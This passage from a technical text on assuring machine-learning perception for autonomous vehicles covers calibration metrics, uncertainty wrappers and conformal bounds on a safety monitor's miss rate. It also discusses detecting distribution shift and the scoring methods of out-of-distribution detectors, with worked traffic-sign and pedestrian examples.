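$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share correct}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\bigr|$$

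The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) need no bins:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i-k_i)^2, \qquad \text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl[k_i \ln c_i + (1-k_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr]$$

Lower is better for all three. (Many papers use versions that compare the probabilities of all classes with the true label, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.)

Suppose a network classifies 10,000 traffic signs, including 200 stop signs, and outputs a confidence of 0.97 every time.

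| Signs | Share correct | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 97% | 0 | 0.029 | 0.13 |
| 9,800 other signs | 98% | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.10 |
| 200 stop signs | 48% | 0.49 | 0.490 | 1.84 |

The network is perfectly calibrated over all signs, but for stop signs its confidence implies a failure probability of 3%, while the true rate is 52%, about 17 times as high. The stop-sign function is needed only when a stop sign is present, so 0.52 belongs in the risk equation. A confidence of 0.5 for every stop sign would have given a Brier score of 0.25, about half the network's score.

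Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) explain in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a network can get a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) without distinguishing any input from another, by always outputting its overall accuracy. The Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL) are proper scoring rules, so a network gets the best expected score by outputting the true probabilities. But the NLL can depend mostly on a few extreme outputs, since a mistake at confidence 0.9999 has a loss of 9.2 and one at 0.97 only 3.5. The Brier score is insensitive to rare events.

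This insensitivity is easy to see in the example. Suppose a second network has the same accuracy but outputs 0.98 for other signs and 0.48 for stop signs, which is right for both. Its overall Brier score is 0.024 instead of 0.029, a small reward for correcting an enormous error. The score has three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{variance} - \text{resolution} + \text{unreliability}$$

The variance depends only on the error rate and is 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0291 for both networks. The unreliability measures miscalibration and is zero for both. The resolution measures how well the confidence separates inputs with different error rates, and is 0 for the first network and 0.0049 for the second.

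In operation, calibrating each class separately would only partly help, because the network gives each missed stop sign a label other than "stop sign". The 104 missed stop signs are scattered among roughly 9,800 outputs with other labels and make up about 1% of them. A confidence of 0.97 in "speed limit" can be accurate even if the network misses half of all stop signs, so the tester still has to measure $p_f$ on images of stop signs.

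### Objects without a box

The problem is worse for object detectors, because an object that the detector never proposed has no box and therefore no confidence. The usual measure, the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), compares confidence with precision, the share of boxes that match a real object. Suppose a detector outputs 1,000 pedestrian boxes with confidence 0.9, of which 900 are correct, and another 300 pedestrians get no box. The D-ECE is zero, yet the detector has missed a quarter of the 1,200 pedestrians. The D-ECE therefore doesn't measure the relevant failure for functions where only misses matter.

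The candidates that a detector drops for low scores contain some information about the objects it misses. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov et al., 2026) tested two detectors that consider 900 candidate objects per scene, one using camera images and the other lidar, which measures distances by laser. If the scores were calibrated even for low-scoring candidates, 1,000 dropped candidates with a score of 0.03 would include about 30 real objects, and a developer could estimate the number of misses by adding up the scores of the dropped candidates. But the paper evaluated calibration only at thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60, and the sum would still leave out any object that had no candidate.

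Their results also show that the calibration of confidence scores depends heavily on which failure the scores are meant to predict. They fitted an isotonic regression for each class of the camera detector, which brought the D-ECE down to 3.0% when a box counted as correct if its centre lay within 2 m of the object's. They then compared the same kind of confidence with a measure of location quality that falls steadily from 1 for a perfectly placed box to 0 for one that is 2 m off, and the error was 22.9%. The scores were therefore fairly good at estimating whether there was an object nearby, but not how accurately the detector had located it.

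The classes in their dataset, nuScenes, are very unequal in size, so the researchers average the errors over classes to count rare ones equally. For the lidar detector, a single isotonic regression for all classes left a D-ECE of 9.9%, while a separate one for each class left 1.9%. As in the stop-sign example, a correction fitted to all classes at once mostly fits the common ones.

To check predicted variances, the tester measures what share of true values falls inside the predicted 50% interval, the 90% interval and so on. Beemelmanns and colleagues average the gaps between these shares and the nominal percentages. They include only boxes that match an object, which excludes the largest position errors, so a variance calibrated this way can't give the probability of being off by 3 m.

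### Error rates among accepted outputs

A monitor that rejects uncertain outputs doesn't need calibrated probabilities. It only needs a good ranking. The tester sorts the test outputs from least to most uncertain and calculates, for every acceptance rate $a$, the error rate $r(a)$ among the accepted outputs. The resulting plot is the risk–coverage curve, where "risk" means this error rate and "coverage" the acceptance rate. Each point on the curve gives the share of demands inside the ODD that end in a failure without an alarm:

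$$p_f(1-d_f) = a\cdot r(a)$$

Suppose a network fails on 200 of 10,000 demands, so $p_f = 0.02$. The monitor accepts the 8,000 least uncertain outputs, which include 40 failures. The error rate among accepted outputs is 40/8,000 = 0.005, and unflagged failures make up 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.004 of all demands. The monitor catches 160 of the 200 failures, so $d_f = 0.8$, and $p_f(1 - d_f)$ = 0.02 × 0.2 gives the same 0.004. It also rejects 1,840 of the 9,800 correct outputs, a false-alarm rate of 19%.

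For the risk estimate, the tester again needs an upper bound and not the observed rate. With 40 failures in 8,000 outputs, the bound at a confidence of 0.9999 is about 0.0086. It holds only if the tester chose the threshold before looking at these outputs. Otherwise the threshold will tend to sit where the sample happened to contain few failures. (Conformal prediction offers ways of choosing thresholds with a guarantee.)

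The curve depends only on how the uncertainty estimates are ranked, so dividing them all by ten would ruin their calibration but leave the curve unchanged. Temperature scaling also leaves the curve unchanged when a detector has a single score per class and the monitor covers only one class, so it can improve calibration without improving the monitor.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average of $r(a)$ over all acceptance rates. For a network with $p_f = 0.02$, random ranking gives an area of 0.02 and perfect ranking about 0.0002. The area depends on the quality of both the network and the ranking. A network with $p_f = 0.002$ and a useless monitor gets 0.002, which is lower, and therefore better, than many poor networks with decent monitors would get. The area also averages over acceptance rates that no operator would choose, such as 5%. For a risk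 estimate, the point on the curve at the planned threshold is more useful than the area.

### Uncertainty wrappers

Few of the methods described so far produce a failure probability with a stated statistical confidence. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, proposed a separate component for this purpose. An uncertainty wrapper treats the network as a black box and gives an upper bound on its error rate for the current operating condition. Developers build it in these steps:

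- They choose quality factors that people can understand and the machine can measure, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens.
- They run the network on labelled images and fit a decision tree that sorts the images by these factors into groups with similar error rates. One group might be "dark, heavy rain".
- They run the network on fresh images that represent the ODD, and count the failures in each group.
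- They calculate an upper confidence bound for each group. If 12 of 1,000 images fail, the observed rate is 1.2%, but the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 2.7%.

A second part, the scope model, estimates the probability that the machine has left its intended conditions, for example from its satellite position.

Each group's bound is a failure rate for one situation, so the risk calculation can weight it by how often the situation occurs, as Herd and colleagues did with weather and time of day. Bounding each group separately requires a lot of data. A group of 200 images without a single failure shows only that the failure rate is below 3.4%, at 99.9% confidence. To meet the stop-sign target in every group, the developers would need 4,601 failure-free images for each group, or about 92,000 for a tree with 20 groups.

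Groß and colleagues built a wrapper for a network that classifies German traffic signs. They added simulated rain, haze, darkness and other defects to series of ten images of each sign, and took a majority vote over the network's classifications of the images seen so far. The vote reduced the average error rate from 7.9% to 5.6%. When the wrapper also used factors such as how often the votes had agreed, it could bound the probability of error at 0.0072 for 65.9% of cases, with 99.9% confidence.

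If a car accepted only these cases, and each counted as one demand, the share of unflagged failures would be at most 0.659 × 0.0072 = 0.0047. This bound is more than twice the stop-sign target of 0.002, even though the car would reject about a third of all outputs.

The 99.9% confidence level is also questionable. The calibration data contained about 110,000 images but only 392 physical signs, each shown in 28 simulated settings with ten images per setting. A bound calculated from image counts is valid only if errors are independent across images, which they aren't for images of the same sign. If each sign counted only once, even 392 correct results would support a bound no lower than 1.7%. The right bound probably lies between that figure and the one calculated from image counts. The same concern applies to Jöckel and colleagues' wrapper for classifying blood cells, since its 2.3 million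 calibration cells came from 33 donors.

Groß and colleagues also tested a rule that multiplies the uncertainties of successive images as if their errors were independent, and found that almost all of its estimates were too low. The rule's overconfidence, the part of the Brier score that comes from underestimated errors, was 0.0056, compared with 0.00004 when they did not combine the uncertainties. Yet its total Brier score was slightly better (0.0490 against 0.0498), so a tester who compared only the totals would have picked the more dangerous method. The wrapper that used the whole series had a Brier score of 0.0356 and no measured overconfidence.

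A bound applies to a group as a whole, not to each input in it. Gerber and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector whose estimated uncertainty may jump when the distance changes from 14.9 m to 15.1 m, because the decision tree has a boundary there. They tried several ways to smooth such jumps. Random forests, which average many trees, gave the most promising Brier scores but were harder to interpret. Variation inside a group is more worrying than the jumps, which don't invalidate the bound. A car that mostly meets pedestrians at the far end of a distance range will have a higher error rate than the group's bound indicates. And if the detector has missed the pedestrian, the wrapper needs to get the distance from another sensor.

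Neither Groß and colleagues nor Jöckel and colleagues built a scope model, because all their data came from inside the intended scope. Their results can support a value for failures inside the ODD, but not values for $p_o$ or $d_o$.

### Calibration when conditions change

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of how calibration holds up under shift. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, each at five strengths. On CIFAR-10, plain softmax had an ECE of 0.288 or more on a quarter of the 80 distorted versions. The corresponding value was 0.180 with temperature scaling, 0.174 with Monte Carlo dropout and 0.110 with an ensemble of ten networks. The order was the same on ImageNet, with values of 0.164, 0.129, 0.109 and 0.053 respectively. Temperature scaling did well on undistorted images but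 got worse as the distortion increased, because the researchers had chosen $T$ on undistorted images. Five networks gave most of the ensemble's advantage.

The advantage of ensembles has not carried over to 3D object detection. In tests by Beemelmanns and colleagues, an ensemble of six detectors had a D-ECE of 9.1% on ordinary camera data and 16.0% on lidar data, slightly worse than the uncorrected single detectors (8.6% and 15.5%). Monte Carlo dropout did no better. This is probably because boxes from different detectors have to be matched before they can be averaged, whereas class probabilities can be averaged directly. In crowded scenes the matching merged neighbouring objects, and the ensemble also detected objects less accurately.

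To test the effect of shift, the researchers applied ten kinds of simulated corruption to the data, at three strengths. They fitted all corrections on ordinary data. Their own method also measures how closely a candidate object resembles correctly detected training objects, and lowers the confidence assigned to unfamiliar candidates.

| Detector and correction | D-ECE, ordinary data | D-ECE, corrupted data |
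|---|---|---|
| Camera, none | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Camera, isotonic regression per class | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Camera, the same with familiarity | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Lidar, none | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Lidar, isotonic regression per class | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Lidar, the same with familiarity | 1.8% | 6.9% |

Under corruption, the corrected lidar detector's error nearly quadrupled but was still less than a third of the uncorrected detector's. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that detectors with standard corrections end up with errors close to the uncalibrated detector's. This matches the results for temperature scaling with one setting for all classes (12.3% against 13.0% for the camera), but not those for the per-class regressions in the table. The familiarity measure improved these regressions only slightly. It helped more with a real change of location, reducing the D-ECE from 5.1% to 3.6% for a camera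 detector trained and calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore.

Even the smallest of these errors, 1.8% on ordinary data, is nine times the stop-sign target of 0.2%. The most confident outputs may be better calibrated than this average, but a developer would have to show that separately. The errors on corrupted data are averages over ten corruptions, so the error on the worst one could be much larger.

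With radar, how the methods compare depends heavily on the measure. *Von Mises-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (Kulkarni and Reddy, 2026) uses simulated data to compare an ensemble of three networks with an evidential network at estimating the directions of up to two vehicles. Each network in the ensemble outputs a direction and a spread, using the von Mises distribution, the counterpart of the normal distribution for angles. For two vehicles under ordinary conditions, 80% of the ensemble's estimates and 74% of the evidential network's were within 5° of the true direction.

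The evidential network's predicted standard deviation was around 10° or more. A normal distribution that wide would put only about 38% of errors within 5°, so this network was probably underconfident. The ensemble's standard deviations of 4° to 10° fit its errors better.

For the shifted data, the researchers moved the vehicles to 80 m, beyond the 10 to 75 m used in training, with a weak signal. In a harder version they also distorted the signal. The area under the risk–coverage curve rose from 9.2° to 37.3° for the ensemble, and from 17.9° to 33.5° for the evidential network. It seems to follow that the evidential network coped better with the shift. But the "risk" in this study is not an error rate:

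$$\text{risk} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{2}\left(\text{error}_i^2 + \sigma_i^2\right)}$$

The formula penalises a network for reporting high uncertainty, even when that uncertainty is justified. On the hardest data, the ensemble's standard deviation reached 80°. If both directions had that standard deviation, the risk would be 113° even if both estimates were exactly right, although a monitor could easily have rejected such an output. The curves also cross. Up to an acceptance rate of about 45%, the ensemble's risk on shifted data was only 8° to 10°, compared with about 22° for the evidential network. A developer who could tolerate rejecting more than half of such outputs would choose the ensemble despite the larger area under its curve.

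Kulkarni and Reddy also used this risk as a score to detect inputs from a damaged antenna, with up to eight of 16 receiver channels missing. The evidential network's score was higher for a damaged input than for an undamaged one in 97% to 99% of pairs, and the ensemble's in 94% to 96%. However, a monitor on the road could not compute this score, because it includes the true error, which is not available there.

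Making a detector more robust can worsen its calibration. *Improving Single Domain-Generalized Object Detection* (2024) reports that more varied training images helped a detector cope with new conditions but worsened its calibration in both familiar and new conditions. Aligning the detector's outputs across the variations then improved calibration in new conditions. According to the review *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a detector can become overconfident or underconfident after a shift, the error can differ by class, object size and image region, and correcting it without labels from the new conditions is difficult. Developers who have enough of these labels to recalibrate the confidence can also use them to measure the failure rate directly.

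## Conformal bounds on error and on missed alarms

Conformal prediction can bound how often a network is wrong, even if the network's confidence scores are badly calibrated. It compares the score of each new input with the scores of labelled examples. The method works with any network and any score, but it outputs a set of possible answers instead of a single one.

### Split conformal prediction

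The most common version splits the labelled data, using one part for training and the other for calibration:

- The developer sets aside $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training.
- For each example, the developer calculates a score that is higher the worse the network's output fits the true label. For a classifier, this can be 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true class.
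- The developer sorts the scores and takes the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the error level that the developer will accept.
- For a new input, the software scores every possible label and outputs all labels that score no higher than the threshold.

With 999 examples and an error level of 5%, $k$ is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950, so the threshold is the 950th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.97. The softmax example in the previous section had probabilities of 0.94 for "stop sign", 0.05 for "yield sign" and 0.02 for "speed limit". Their scores are 0.06, 0.95 and 0.98, so the software outputs the set {stop sign, yield sign}.

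The method assumes that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. Under this assumption, the new example's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it is among the lowest 950 with a probability of 95%. The general guarantee is

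$$P\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $C(X_{n+1})$ is the set for the new input and $Y_{n+1}$ its true label. This probability is the conformal coverage.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the probability is over the draw of both the calibration set and the new input. Coverage with any one calibration set may be higher or lower. With 999 calibration examples and no tied scores, coverage lies between about 93.6% and 96.3% for 95% of calibration sets.

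The guarantee is also an average over inputs. In the earlier example with 10,000 traffic signs, 2% were stop signs, so the sets could leave out the right label for every stop sign and still have 95% coverage overall. For the stop-sign function, the developer should therefore calibrate only on images of stop signs. If the car then stops whenever the set includes "stop sign", it misses at most a share $\alpha$ of stop signs on average, though it may make many needless stops.

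In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) calculated a conformal interval for each of the four coordinates of an object's box. They set the error level for each coordinate to $\alpha/4$, so that all four intervals contain the true coordinates with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. They also divided each calibration error by the uncertainty that the network had predicted for it, which makes the intervals wider for hard objects and narrower for easy ones. On three driving datasets, the scaled intervals fitted the objects more tightly than intervals of constant width, with up to 19% higher overlap and no loss of coverage. But like confidence scores, these intervals can't account for pedestrians for whom the detector produced no box.

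### Bounding a monitor's miss rate

For a risk assessment, the most useful variant bounds a monitor's miss rate, which is $1-d_f$ in the risk equation. Suppose that a monitor gives each output a suspicion score and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. The developer collects $n$ recorded failures that played no part in building the monitor and sets the threshold to the lowest score among them. The monitor then misses the next failure only if it scores lower than all $n$. If the failures are exchangeable,

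$$P(\text{miss}) \le \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

A bound of 1% therefore needs at least 99 recorded failures. More failures allow a higher threshold, which makes false alarms rarer. With 999 failures, for example, the threshold can be set at the tenth lowest score for the same 1% bound.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, applied this idea to a system that warns drivers when another road user is about to get too close. The system used a motion-forecasting network's predicted distance to other road users as its score. They tested it on two driving datasets, calibrating with only 50 to 70 dangerous situations on nuScenes and about 50 on the other. The average miss rate stayed within the bound on both datasets, and the false-alarm rate on nuScenes was well below 1%.

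The bound holds even for a useless monitor. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues predicted when a robot arm would fail to pick up an object. When the monitor used the network's own estimate of success as its score, it missed 5% of failures and had a false-alarm rate of 11%. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its bound, but the monitor raised an alarm for 90% to 95% of successful grasps.

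For a safety case, it also matters that the 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 failures that the developer might have collected. The actual machine has one threshold, from one set. If scores have no ties and failures are independent, the probability that this monitor's true miss rate exceeds $x$ is $(1-x)^n$. For $n = 99$ and $x = 0.01$, that is 37%. A developer who wants the stop-sign calculation's confidence of 0.9999 needs far more failures:

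| Bound on the miss rate | Failures needed, on average over calibration sets | Failures needed, at a confidence of 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 88 |
| 1% | 99 | 917 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 9,206 |

The results of Luo and colleagues show this spread. At an error level of 6%, the miss rate had a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points over 100 random splits of the data, which is more than half the error level. They report this as a variance of 0.0014 and call it very low. Part of the spread comes from the small test sets, and part from differences between the calibrated monitors.

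An assessor can use the average bound for the expected value of $R$, because $p_f(1-d_f)$ is proportional to the miss rate, but needs the last column to state a confidence for one particular monitor. In either case, collecting failures takes many demands. A network with a failure probability of 0.002 produces 99 failures in about 49,500 demands. The method also can't supply $d_o$, because no representative sample exists for it.

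Some developers calibrate on normal operation instead, because failures are scarce. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) sets the threshold of a robot's failure detector using successful runs only. This limits the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate, so it gives no value for $d_f$.

### Failures that leave no trace in the score

In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) tested two small object detectors as fire alarms on 4,306 images, using the highest confidence among an image's predicted boxes as its alarm score. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%.

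He then used half the images to set a threshold meant to keep the miss rate to at most 5% and tested it on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits. The average miss rates for the two detectors were 4.8% and 4.9%. Their typical thresholds were 0.28 and 0.42, and their false-alarm rates were 2.3% and 1.4%. With a 1% bound on the miss rate, the false-alarm rates rose to 9.2% and 6.9%.

Strict bounds cause so many alarms because some fires had no effect on the score. On the images that one detector missed most badly, it produced no box, even at a confidence of 0.001. If one of 99 recorded failures has a score of zero, the rule sets the threshold to zero, and the monitor raises an alarm at every image. A useful bound therefore can't be lower than the share of failures whose scores are indistinguishable from those of normal operation.

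### Conformal risk control

A monitor either catches a failure or misses it, but an object detector may find four pedestrians in an image and miss a fifth. Conformal risk control, the method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced, bounds the average of such partial losses. The developer defines a loss between 0 and 1 for each image, such as the share of pedestrians missed, and calculates the average loss $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ on $n$ calibration images for each setting $\lambda$ of the detector. A higher $\lambda$ is more cautious, for example because it lowers the confidence threshold. The developer then uses the least cautious setting for which

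$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The second term treats the next image as if it had the maximum loss. With 99 images and $\alpha = 0.05$, the average observed loss may be at most 4.04%. If the images are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next one is at most 5%. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels that a network misses in images of the gut. Over 1,000 random splits, the average share missed was 9.87%.

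The loss must never increase as the setting becomes more cautious. The share of missed objects meets this condition, but a loss that also counted false alarms might not. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. The bound also applies only to the average loss. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method to the average of the worst losses, which is closer to what matters for rare accidents, but it needs the same two assumptions.

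As in the test for $p_f$, the choice of unit matters. Suppose that half of all images show one pedestrian and half show 20, and that a detector finds every lone pedestrian but misses 20% of those in crowds. The average loss per image is 10%, but the detector misses 19% of all pedestrians.

### Detecting a change while the machine runs

All these bounds depend on exchangeability, which conformal scores can also test as new inputs arrive. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) calculate a p-value for each new input, the share of calibration examples that look at least as strange as that input. The p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed, but small ones accumulate if the machine has entered unfamiliar conditions.

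A conformal martingale measures this accumulation. It works like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on small p-values. Each p-value $p_i$ multiplies the capital by a factor:

$$M = \prod_i \epsilon\, p_i^{\epsilon-1}, \qquad 0<\epsilon<1$$

With $\epsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, and one of 0.5 reduces it to 0.71 of its value. For independent, evenly spread p-values the average factor is exactly 1, so the capital has no tendency to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Ten p-values of 0.01 in a row would raise it to almost 10 million. (Cai and Koutsoukos average over all values of $\epsilon$ to avoid having to choose one.)

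To measure strangeness, they train a second network to compress and reconstruct familiar images, and use the reconstruction error as the score. They make several random reconstructions of each frame and calculate $M_t$ from their p-values. A cumulative sum then adds up the evidence over successive frames:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log M_{t-1} - \delta)$$

The constant $\delta$ pulls the sum back towards zero while the frames look normal. The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold.

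Cai and Koutsoukos tested this in a simulator, with a car that had to brake from 90–100 km/h behind a stopped vehicle. A network estimated the distance from camera images, and its training data contained only light rain. In 92 of 200 runs, the rain became heavier than in training. In one of these, the distance error reached almost 11 m, and the car collided. At every setting tested, the cumulative-sum monitor detected all 92 changes and raised at most two false alarms in the other 108 runs. With only 92 changes to detect, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3.2% at 95% confidence. The monitor took just under one second on average to detect the change, and a car at 95 km/h covers about 25 m in that time.

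The theoretical limit on false alarms doesn't apply to this monitor. Its reconstructions all come from the same frame, so one unusual frame produces many small p-values. In a normal run, a single speed-limit sign raised the sum. A second version uses a sliding window of successive frames, but these are correlated too. Cai and Koutsoukos warn that without the window, the martingale would keep growing even when nothing has changed. Developers therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate.

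In another test, with misleading lines painted on the road, the monitors raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. Detection is harder on real images than in simulated rain. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a related monitor for airport images, trained on aircraft and ground vehicles, with people as the unknown class. When an unknown image was paired with a known one, the monitor gave the unknown image the higher score about 85% of the time.

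### Where the guarantee breaks

A change in weather or light can break the guarantee even for ordinary objects. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, applied conformal risk control to YOLOv8x, a widely used object detector, and allowed it to miss 20% of the objects in an image on average. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% at night. On a second dataset of bad-weather images, it missed 25.1% in fog when a single threshold was used for all conditions.

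Conditions other than the weather also change. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compared road-test data from different weeks and found more U-turns after a change of route, more large vehicles cutting in, and roadworks that made the test car slow down. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) adds that a change in how common each class is can alter overall coverage, because coverage differs between classes. A miss-rate bound is less sensitive to this kind of change because the developer calibrates it only on failures. It still holds if failures become more frequent, provided that the mix of failures stays the same.

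Correlated images make the evidence look stronger than it is, as they did for the uncertainty wrappers. If 99 frames with failures come from only three approaches to a junction, the bound is closer to 1/4 than to 1/100. Luo and colleagues avoided this by taking one trajectory from each driving scene. They also point out that the guarantee applies to each future case separately. If a fleet drives into the same fog, many monitors may miss failures at once. The expected number of misses is the same as with independent failures, but the misses are concentrated on a few days.

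Detection can be much worse for rare subgroups than on average. In Sandireddy's test, with a threshold set for 95% detection, only about 92% of the images with smoke but no fire were detected, and smoke is often the first sign of a fire. If a group makes up 1% of all failures, every failure in it could be missed without violating a 1% bound on the share of failures missed.

### Weighting, adaptive thresholds and group-wise calibration

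Weighting gives more influence to calibration examples that resemble the new conditions. Each example's weight is its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones. The developer has to know or estimate this ratio, the relation between input and label must stay the same, and anything that occurs in the new conditions must have been possible in the old ones. Weighting therefore cannot correct for a kind of failure that could never have appeared in the calibration data.

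Weighting also makes the bound looser. Suppose a developer has 90 failures from daytime and 9 from night, but half of the fleet's failures will now happen at night. Each night failure then needs ten times the weight of a day failure. If the lowest score belongs to a night failure, that failure has about 5% of the total weight, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5%.

Results with estimated weights vary widely. The study of road-test data reweighted performance measures from one week to match two later weeks, leaving errors of 0.96% and 0.50%. The method did little when the change was more drastic. *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Lab-to-Track Thermal Transfer in EV Motorsport Powertrains* (2026) tested a real shift in load and outside temperature, although it concerns temperatures in electric racing cars rather than perception. Coverage fell from 95.0% to 70.1%, and weighting recovered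 about 2.3 percentage points.

Adaptive thresholds don't need to know how conditions have changed. In the method that Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, the software updates its error level after every case:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the step size. For a target of 5%, one error tightens the level as much as 19 correct cases relax it. This update keeps the long-run error rate near the target even under arbitrary shifts, but it reacts only after errors have occurred, and it needs the true answer each time. That need is a serious obstacle for a monitor of perception failures because, as Taylor and colleagues note, nothing indicates during driving that an object was missed.

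Group-wise calibration sets a separate threshold for each condition. Taylor and colleagues did this for each kind of weather and time of day, which brought the share of missed objects back to 20% or less in every condition. The resulting thresholds produced 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image on the bad-weather images. At night, on the other dataset, they produced 43 to 117 per image, which would make the detector useless for most braking systems. The detector also never found 11% to 18% of objects at any threshold, so no calibration could have met a 10% limit on missed objects in every condition.

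Group-wise calibration assumes that the examples within each group are exchangeable, for example that fog in one city is like fog in another. The software must also recognise the group during operation, but the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not isolate fog. Where the group is unknown, the developer can apply the lowest group threshold to every input, which preserves each group's bound but adds false alarms. Above all, each group needs its own data, as in an uncertainty wrapper. A 1% bound on the miss rate in each of 20 conditions requires 1,980 recorded failures, which a network that fails on 1 in 500 demands would produce in about 990,000 demands.

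## How out-of-distribution detectors score an input, and what their benchmarks measure

A conformal threshold can bound a monitor's miss rate with any score, but with a poor score the monitor raises an alarm at nearly every input. OOD detectors differ mainly in how they calculate the score $s(x)$, which should be high for familiar inputs. They raise an alarm if

$$s(x) < \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. Developers usually choose $\tau$ so that the detector accepts 95% of ordinary inputs. With 1,000 ordinary images, for example, $\tau$ would lie just above the 50th lowest score. They don't need any OOD images for this, but the choice fixes only the false-alarm rate, at 5%. How many OOD inputs the detector catches depends on the score and on what those inputs are.

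### Scores from the network's output

The simplest score is the network's own confidence, the maximum softmax probability $\max_k p_k$. In the earlier softmax example, raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for three traffic signs gave a confidence of 0.94. An image with raw scores of 1, −2 and −3 would get the same 0.94, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. The energy score also takes their overall level into account:

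$$s(x) = T \ln \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

With $T=1$, it is 4.07 for one image and 1.07 for the other, so a threshold of 2 would separate them. *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023) explains why the level is informative. Training pushes the features of familiar images (the numbers in the network's last layer before the output) away from zero. The features of unfamiliar images tend to stay closer to zero, which usually makes their raw scores lower.

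ODIN, an older method, also scores an input by its maximum softmax probability. It first divides the network's raw outputs by a temperature and slightly alters the image to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs more clearly.

None of these scores directly measures how common an input is. A classifier estimates the probability of each class given the features, not the probability of the features themselves. Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, train a network so that its features lie on a sphere and cluster around a separate direction for each class. If the features follow the assumed distribution and all classes are equally common, a score of the same form as the energy score rises and falls with the logarithm of the features' probability density.

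### Distances and densities

Other detectors measure how far the features $h$ of a new input are from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis score uses the average features $\mu_c$ of each class and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features spread around these averages:

$$s(x) = -\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

A deviation of 2 counts as 1 in a direction where the training features have a standard deviation of 2, but as 400 where their standard deviation is 0.1. The formula assumes that each class forms a single cloud of the same shape. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this assumption by using the distance to the $k$-th closest training example, but it must store the training features and search them for every input. Liu and Qin avoid the search by measuring the angle between the features and the network's weights for the predicted class, and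 adding a term for the size of the features. Their detector runs about as fast as one that uses softmax confidence.

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, so its score can be the estimated likelihood $\log p(x)$. An autoencoder, the kind of network that Cai and Koutsoukos used for their simulated car, gives a score based on the error of its reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

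$$s(x) = -\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$$

Some detectors score an input by its reconstruction error, since a model trained only on familiar images should reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. Hodge and colleagues report that this score is less accurate near the edge of the training distribution, and that combining it with a Mahalanobis distance in the compressed representation can help.

### Comparing objects with words

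Some recent detectors use large models trained on other data. CLIP, for example, learned from pairs of images and texts to represent both as lists of numbers, with similar lists for matching pairs. Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026), in *ALOOD*, use its text half to detect unknown objects in lidar data. They keep an existing object detector unchanged and train small additional layers that turn each object's features into a vector $v$ close to CLIP's vector for a sentence such as "This object is a pedestrian." The score is

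$$s = \lVert v\rVert \cdot \max_i \cos(v,t_i),$$

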